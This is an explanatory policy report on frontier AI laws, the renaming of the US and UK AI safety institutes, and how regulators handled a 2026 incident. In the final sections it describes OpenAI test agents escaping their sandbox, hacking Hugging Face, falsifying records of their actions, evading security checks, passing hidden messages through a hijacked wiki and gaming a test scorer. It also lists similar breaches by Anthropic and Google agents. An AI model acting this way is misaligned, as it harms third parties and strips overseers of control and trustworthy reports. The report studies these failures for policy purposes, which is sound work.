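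On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published a long guide to putting such laws into practice. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that if governments act on AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to produce that evidence, because it makes companies disclose what they know while letting them design their own safety practices.

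In their guide, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that the first decisions about implementing SB 53 are unusually important because they will influence how California manages AI risk for years. Officials must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how to sort incident reports so that the urgent ones get attention. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also think California should not stop at SB 53, and want the state to build up the organisations that test and assess models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

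The guide's request for more incident information carries some weight because its writers are close to the law, including Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53. For the same reason, the guide is not an independent test of whether the approach works. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, OES has yet to issue its first summary, and the act's text provides much less verification than the phrase "trust but verify" suggests.

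The guide's list of contributors also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, Michael Chen has joined OES, Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. A state office that receives a technical report will need someone who can judge whether the developer's explanation is plausible, but the companies it supervises want to hire the same people.

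### Attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject, or it can pass rules that make it impossible to comply with both federal and state law. SB 53 includes a clause stating that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. According to TechRepublic, the sponsors argued that one national framework is better than a patchwork of state rules. But the bill contained no such framework, and Republican governors joined Democrats in opposing the ban. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill and failed again.

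President Trump issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. Its stated aim, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, is a national policy that burdens AI companies as little as possible. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

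A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order preempted nothing, and that the government would need a court ruling or further action by a federal agency to block a state law. The government could argue in court that the states are interfering with interstate trade, but that argument is uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California enforce rules on pork sold in the state even though nearly all the affected farmers were elsewhere.

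The order has not stopped states from legislating. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its law the following spring. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. *AI Policy Contagion*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes these laws, objects that some states are getting around the order by combining frontier-model rules with online protections for children.

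### A federal version of the state laws

The Great American AI Act is a more serious threat to the state laws because it offers a replacement for them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. According to the Institute for Law & AI, one section covers transparency and incident reporting and resembles SB 53 and the RAISE Act, while another would have independent organisations audit developers. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI safety institute, and put it in charge of both the reporting and the audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's requirements for frontier models closely follow those in the three states.

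The same draft includes a three-year freeze on state regulation, though accounts differ on how much it would cover. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the act would not override AI laws that states had already passed. Even if that is correct, a freeze could stop New York from adding audits or California from widening its definition of an incident. Because AI changes quickly, a rule that states could not amend from 2027 to 2030 might remain in force but miss most of the incidents that matter.

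OpenAI made a more explicit offer in the same week. It proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (examined in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). This would preserve much of what the states have built, including the reporting duty, and let a frontier developer answer to one regulator and lobby one legislature.

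As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any law that overrides the three state acts, so developers have to prepare for all three. California's has been in force for 11 months, and New York is registering companies for its law, which takes effect in less than four weeks.

### One national rule or several state ones?

The argument for a national rule is strong in principle. A frontier model is available in every state on the day of its release, so an incident rarely concerns only one state. The federal government also has intelligence agencies, national laboratories and a testing institute that no state can match. In testimony to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*), Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework so that the country can compete, and warned against importing Europe's approach to technology.

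The R Street Institute, where Thierer works, adds that states copy one another's mistakes. In 2025 California expanded a law on labelling AI-generated content, and Newsom soon asked legislators to fix it before it took effect. By then, according to R Street, the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. The example supports the warning about rapid imitation, but it doesn't show that frontier developers face contradictory rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' laws share a core template, with matching definitions and thresholds. A developer can prepare one incident report within 72 hours and send it to all three states, which costs little for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

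Later state laws have also improved on California's SB 53. New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents and created an office funded by developers. Illinois required audits, which California had dropped. If Congress had made SB 53 the national ceiling in 2025, as some feared it might, neither state could have tried these changes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that California's experience can give Congress evidence about what works. Gathering such evidence takes time, and New York and Illinois have not yet received any reports.

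The state laws may be most valuable as a backup if the federal government stops doing its part. A federal reporting duty would depend on a federal agency to receive the reports and act on them, and creating an office by statute doesn't guarantee that it will be staffed. Congress created the White House pandemic office that way, and it stood empty for a year. If a future president neglected CAISI in the same way, state officials could still use their own legal powers to collect reports and act on them. If Congress had preempted the state laws, there would be nobody else to report to.

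Congress can get most of the advantages of uniformity without giving up that protection. It could set one definition and one deadline, require developers to copy their reports to the states, and let state attorneys general sue when the federal agency does not, as they already can under the federal law on children's online privacy. Under New York's act, a company may satisfy the state's reporting duty by following an approved federal standard, but it must send New York's office a copy of every report at the same time. The version of Illinois's act that the state senate passed would go further and accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits.

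## Why were the AI safety institutes renamed in 2025, and what changed in their work?

The draft Great American AI Act would put CAISI in charge of federal incident reporting, so the agency's condition matters to anyone planning for an AI accident. CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and some critics took the removal of "safety" from both names as a sign that the two governments were losing interest in dangerous models. The British institute is still well funded and influential. CAISI also kept testing models, but in 2026 it lost two directors, and the White House restricted what it could publish.

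### Two offices without a law of their own

Both governments announced their institutes in early November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley Park summit. Until then, officials had depended almost entirely on what developers chose to tell them about their models. The institutes were supposed to employ people who could test frontier models themselves.

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier that year with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament created it. Its founding paper listed four subjects for testing: abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as hacking; effects on society, including biased decisions; the security of AI systems themselves; and loss of human control.

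The American institute started smaller. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024, and by early 2025 it had more than two dozen employees in Washington and San Francisco. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. NIST traced the institute's origin to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In April 2024, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that writing safety guidelines and working with allies, businesses and civil society were fundamental to the institute's job.

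The US AI Safety Institute had no power to demand anything from a company. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release, but either could have refused. Some members of Congress tried to authorise the institute by statute, but their bill did not pass before the session ended.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute survived because it was by then an office of NIST with money from Congress, but its position looked weak. The head of NIST had just left, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February. Later that month, Fortune (2025) reported fears that layoffs would cripple the institute.

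### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, that studies topics including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise.

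Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's claim is wrong about bias, which had been part of the founding plan, but more accurate about the dangers that could cause a major accident. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name reflected serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

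Those examples all involve people misusing AI, but the government still considered it possible that a model might cause harm without a malicious user. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it told Parliament that risks might also come "from the models themselves" and that the institute was critical to dealing with them. The institute would test models from any country, whether or not the developer had released the weights, and share its research with allies. A minister repeated the statement in the House of Lords the same day (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

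### What the United States changed

The American announcement was more hostile to what came before. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never been able to issue binding rules. He renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, kept it inside NIST and gave it six tasks.

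CAISI kept several of the old institute's tasks. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and test models for abilities that might threaten national security. It would also coordinate with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, as the old institute had begun to do in November 2024 through a joint taskforce on testing. Its new tasks were to measure how American AI compared with foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors in systems from rival countries, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considered burdensome.

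| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Work on bias | The stated aim of advancing "the science of AI safety" |
| Added | Criminal misuse team; partnership with the defence laboratory | Assessments of foreign models and international competition; opposition to foreign regulation |
| Kept | Tests for help with weapons and cyberattacks; research on risks from the models themselves | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary agreements with developers |
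| Legal position | Part of a government department | Part of NIST |

The American mandate is for CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Read strictly, this could exclude loss of control, which was still mostly a prediction in mid-2025. In practice, the staff seem to have been able to work more broadly. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that CAISI still had a head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. CAISI's research blog has also covered AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

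The centre has since changed its name again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". A bill in the House would give the office a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The mandate has changed little despite the new names, so the names are poor evidence of what the staff do.

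### The international network

In November 2024 the US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's list of publications includes an announcement of the network's key practices and open questions for measuring AI systems.

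The United States therefore stayed in a body that its previous government had helped start, while telling CAISI to resist foreign regulation. The new name probably made that easier, because members can work together on measurement without committing to a policy. Britain and the United States also kept working together directly. They had jointly tested American models before release in 2024, and NIST lists another joint project from the summer of 2026.

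Common methods would help after an accident, when two governments testing the same model would want comparable results. But they fall far short of a warning system, because agreeing on how to measure a model does not oblige any member to warn the others about what it finds.

### Two readings of the new names

Carvao (2025), writing a month after the American change, called it a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. One critic of the British change, quoted by UKAuthority, welcomed fast action on criminal misuse but feared that a narrower institute would leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, pointing out that using frontier models in defence can threaten national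 security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

The more hopeful reading is that the new names protected the institutes' work from politicians who disliked the word "safety". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie described the American change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties. He was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had good reason to welcome CAISI publicly as a continuation, since this made it harder for the administration to treat it as something else.

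The critics were right that the institutes dropped some subjects. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a biased system can now expect less help from the British institute. But for preparing for a large accident, it matters more whether the institutes can still test frontier models and whether anyone acts on the results.

### Staff, money and testing

The American office stayed about the same size after June 2025. It had roughly 30 staff in 2026, slightly more than in early 2025, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Congress provided up to $10 million for its regular 2026 budget, the same amount as in 2024. Transformer reports that a government technology fund also lent the office $10 million over two years, which brings its 2026 total to about $15 million.

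Britain's institute has about three times as many people as CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which includes the loan in CAISI's funding, says Britain has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year, although most frontier developers are American.

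Testing continued in both countries. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had evaluated the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and expanded its testing agreements with American developers, although people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. Transformer names Google, Microsoft and xAI as parties to the new agreements. The agreements are good evidence for the hopeful reading, because an administration that wanted only a trade-promotion office would have had little reason to sign them.

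The British institute appears to find more vulnerabilities in its tests than CAISI does. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. The comparison is imperfect because companies choose what to publish and CAISI may have shared findings privately. But a threefold difference in staff would produce a similar gap.

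### What went wrong in 2026

CAISI lost two directors between April and August, even though Mythos had alarmed national security officials and the White House had started to take AI risks more seriously. In April the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre and removed him four days later. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after about three months (The Next Web, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

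The public also began to see less of CAISI's work. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

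The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had "stopped publishing its research". NIST's list includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14. It also includes guidance from October on preparing for incidents and a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The gap seems to be mainly in reports on American models. The old institute published results on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the assessments of individual models that NIST lists since the renaming cover only systems from DeepSeek and Z.ai, so Americans now learn more from their government about the risks of Chinese models than about those of the models most of them use.

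CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to please the industry. Others think direct access to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right about the money, but CAISI's findings are useful in a crisis only if people outside the administration trust them. Publishing the tests would be the easiest way to earn that trust.

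Officials also disagree about who should do the testing. CNN reported that some wanted to send it through the National Security Agency, which already works with CAISI, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would hinder the work. In August the administration finished a framework for testing frontier models. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was voluntary and that the White House had not released it.

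Britain's institute has had less upheaval. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and in September 2025 its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute contributes to the work of regulators and of the National Cyber Security Centre. Its turn towards security, which critics saw as a narrowing of its work, seems to have given it allies elsewhere in government. Those allies could become a problem if the institute has to criticise how the intelligence agencies use AI.

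The hopeful reading fits Britain well. In the United States it fits the first year, when a small team kept its jobs and its testing work under a government that had promised to undo its predecessor's AI policy. We can't know whether the new name saved the office, because nobody tried to keep it going under the old one. The later damage came from decisions about directors, publication and who had influence with the president, and had little to do with the mandate, which hardly changed. Officials could have made all of those decisions under the old name.

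### Powers in an emergency

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, its logs or an explanation. Both rely on voluntary agreements, which work best when a developer wants help finding flaws before a release. After an accident, that developer may expect lawsuits and have far less reason to share its records. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models from companies that would be free to refuse CAISI.

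The institutes' mandates give them no role when an incident occurs. CAISI's October guidance advises developers but gives the centre no authority over them. Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, incident reports go to state officials, so CAISI may learn of an event only if the company or a state chooses to tell it. In Britain, an incident involving hacking would probably go first to the National Cyber Security Centre, with the AI Security Institute helping explain what the model had done.

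The government's handling of Mythos and Fable in 2026 shows how little influence CAISI's expertise can have when officials are in a hurry. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, put export controls on both models. According to Transformer, CAISI had apparently tested the technology only days before Anthropic's models went offline, and Fall was briefed on its capabilities. But the decision resulted from a struggle among the president's chief of staff, the treasury secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. The treasury secretary and the chief of staff then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

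A law could make sure that CAISI is consulted earlier, but neither institute has one yet. Kyle said in November 2024 that Britain would legislate to make its institute an independent body, but no such act appears to have passed. In the United States, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill on June 25, 2026 that would write CAISI into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but it does not appear to have gone further.

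The main difficulty was the amount of funding. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. According to Transformer, House rules kept the bill to a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would only authorise the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

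The bill would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some committee members have considered moving it to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business may conflict with testing companies' products. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with dangerous technology. But moving the office would take time and could lead staff to leave, which is a serious risk for a team of 30.

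CAISI could have a statute and still be left without a leader, like OPPR, the White House pandemic office. Giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish test results, except for details that would help an attacker, would address the problems of 2026 more directly. Requiring developers to give CAISI access after a serious incident would matter most in an emergency, but companies would also have the strongest reason to fight this requirement.

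Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that nothing may happen until "some scary thing happens", and that there could then be sudden interest in strengthening CAISI. The committee's bill would be the most obvious text for Congress to consider at that point, and it would slightly increase the centre's budget while leaving its work roughly the same.

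## How did the existing arrangements perform when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and private code.

OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. It was also the first hard test of the laws and institutions meant to deal with AI incidents. California's reporting law did not apply. The EU's AI Office heard about the breach early, but in December it was still deciding whether to open formal proceedings. Most of what the public knows comes from the two companies and from three outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access on agreed terms.

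### The timeline

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates when the companies published their accounts.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation can continue |
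| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach, which nobody has yet connected to OpenAI |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affects its data |
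| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| July 29 | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff describe the earlier activity, going back to May, at a security conference |
| August 10 | California officials discuss the breach at a legislative hearing |
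| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |
| October | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI learned a week after the attack ended that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage had not heard what the team saw in May, so they did not understand that the agents were cooperating.

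The first failure therefore happened inside the company, more than six weeks before the attack. No reporting law can make a company disclose something its managers have not recognised. A duty to record near misses might still have helped, because someone would have had to write up the May sighting and decide who else should see it.

Public accounts are vaguer about when OpenAI told the authorities. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, on July 31, a European Commission official said OpenAI had informed the Commission before going public. The official said Anthropic had done the same with three similar cases it had just disclosed. OpenAI identified its agents' role on July 20 and announced it the next day, so it must have told the Commission quickly, though perhaps only a day before the public. In the United States, an OpenAI spokesperson said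 the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED, which reported the statement, does not say which authorities or when.

### Why California's law did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the breach happened. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

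SB 53's wording explains most of this. Agents that break out of a test environment and attack another company are out of control in any ordinary sense, but the act counts loss of control only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The harm was also far too small for the act's catastrophe category, and the category for stolen model weights did not apply because the agents had taken Hugging Face's data, not OpenAI's weights.

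The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained small falsifications. Agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

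OES could still reasonably conclude that the event was not reportable. The agents were mostly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and METR found no case of them using false records for a larger purpose. A reportable deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. But the question was less clear-cut than Snow's answer suggests, and METR published its evidence 16 days after he answered. OES later told Mission Local that legislators had not meant SB 53 to cover every hack involving an AI company. A law could exclude routine hacks and still cover an attack that a developer's own agents carried out without instructions.

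The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed the outcome. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that both laws use essentially the same definition, which no AI breakout so far has clearly met.

Other American laws deal with the consequences of an incident rather than the behaviour of a model. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. State laws require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if the behaviour has not yet affected customers, investors or personal data.

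Officials have therefore relied on their powers to investigate. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and weeks later Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success. A subpoena can produce much better evidence than a company's own report, but an attorney general has to know about an incident before sending one.

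### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed the incident "would have been covered by SB 1047", the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. His claim is plausible based on the bill's text, although he was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being right.

SB 1047 defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The increase had to result from one of several causes, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the controls on a model. The Hugging Face attack seems to fit both descriptions, and the bill did not require anyone to have been hurt. The research model that did most of the hacking would also have had to exceed the bill's thresholds for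 computing power and cost. It probably did, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models.

OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not "demonstrably" raise the risk of anything so severe. Nobody can settle that argument, because the bill never became law and no court interpreted it.

A mandatory report also might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI went public about a day after it identified its agents as the attackers, which was within the 72 hours SB 1047 would have given developers to report. The bill would have mattered more for the earlier signs. If the July 5 takeover of OpenAI's internal service had counted as a safety incident, a report would have been due around July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official would have had to understand that report and intervene almost immediately to prevent the attack.

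Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards and supported SB 1047, made a broader claim about prevention. He told Mission Local that the bill's mandatory audits and other duties could have started to address such failures. This is harder to check because it depends on what auditors would have looked at. The governor's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

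### What the EU did

The AI Office had a legal role, but its enforcement powers began only on August 2, about three weeks after the attack. At first it had to rely on what the companies volunteered. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents that the office judged insufficient. The office then sent formal requests for information.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described a first round of requests to leading developers that also asked whether their models run in environments they cannot escape. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its panel of independent experts to discuss loss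 of control.

In early December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Several news reports say that the AI Office has opened an investigation, which is true only in this loose sense. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to begin in December or January. According to Lawfare, requests for information are the first of three powers that the office is meant to use in sequence under the AI Act. The rules for the later stages, including how the Commission opens a case that may end in a fine, took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

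Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta say that the attack arguably caused none of the harms that define a serious incident, since nobody was hurt and it did no serious damage to infrastructure, rights or property. They link to an article by Herbosch and Bastians in support, but Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the incident was reportable. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines are not binding.

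OpenAI had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days started on July 20, when OpenAI found its agents' role, and if its early contact with the Commission counted as a report, it reported well within the deadline. But OpenAI arguably had something to report before Hugging Face was attacked, because the July 5 takeover was a serious breach of its own systems and staff had linked similar activity to its agents a week earlier.

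A second dispute is over which model was responsible. The AI Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model, never intended for release, did most of the hacking. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by late August, also took part and copied some private data into a public dataset. The AI Office could build a case on GPT-5.6 Sol's role, but the case would be weaker because that role was smaller.

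The act also exempts research and testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the act allows this. Because the duty to assess and reduce risks is separate from the duty to report, the Commission could then seek a fine without proving that the attack was a "serious incident".

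The EU still did better than California. A regulator heard about OpenAI's role before the public did, decided the company's account was inadequate, and could legally demand more. But it has taken nearly five months to reach this point, and the public has learned almost nothing about the breach from the AI Office.

### The outside investigation

OpenAI faced pressure for details within days of its announcement. On July 24 the company promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It also agreed to let in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

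The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by OpenAI. By the end they had around 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

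According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks investigators of such an incident should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and got most of the transcripts. They could not run the main research model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The agreed scope did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

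OpenAI set the period for the investigation as June 26 to July 13. This left out the first sightings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Within that period, the researchers could study which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour. The researchers agreed not to examine:

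- whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the security breach extended;
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions. This admission is useful to readers, but it also shows how hard it is for an investigator to be independent of a company that can decline to invite it again.

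Within these limits, METR found that the agents could already produce the answers their test required, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In its own summary, published the same day, OpenAI also said that most agents already had the answers, but it still listed looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The difference matters for predicting what such agents will do next.

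The investigation was much less useful for judging the company. Calvin praised the researchers' work but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". A regulator would most need to understand those failures. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the ignored alert in June and the decision to resume testing in July. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

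### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face breach was one of several in which agents got into systems without permission. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests. In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. They used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fischer and Presta also describe an OpenAI agent breaching a portal for Australian Medicare statistics and Google's Gemini hacking three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it.

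| Incident | How it came to light | When authorities heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI found its own role a week after it ended | European Commission: before July 21 | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Three companies (Anthropic) | Anthropic reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure | European Commission: before July 30 | July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure |
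| German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers found it | European Commission: by September 7 | Early September, about four months after the event |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | OpenAI discovered it | Australian government: a month after OpenAI's discovery | By late September |
| Three companies (Google) | An outside laboratory was running the test | Unclear | Nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked |

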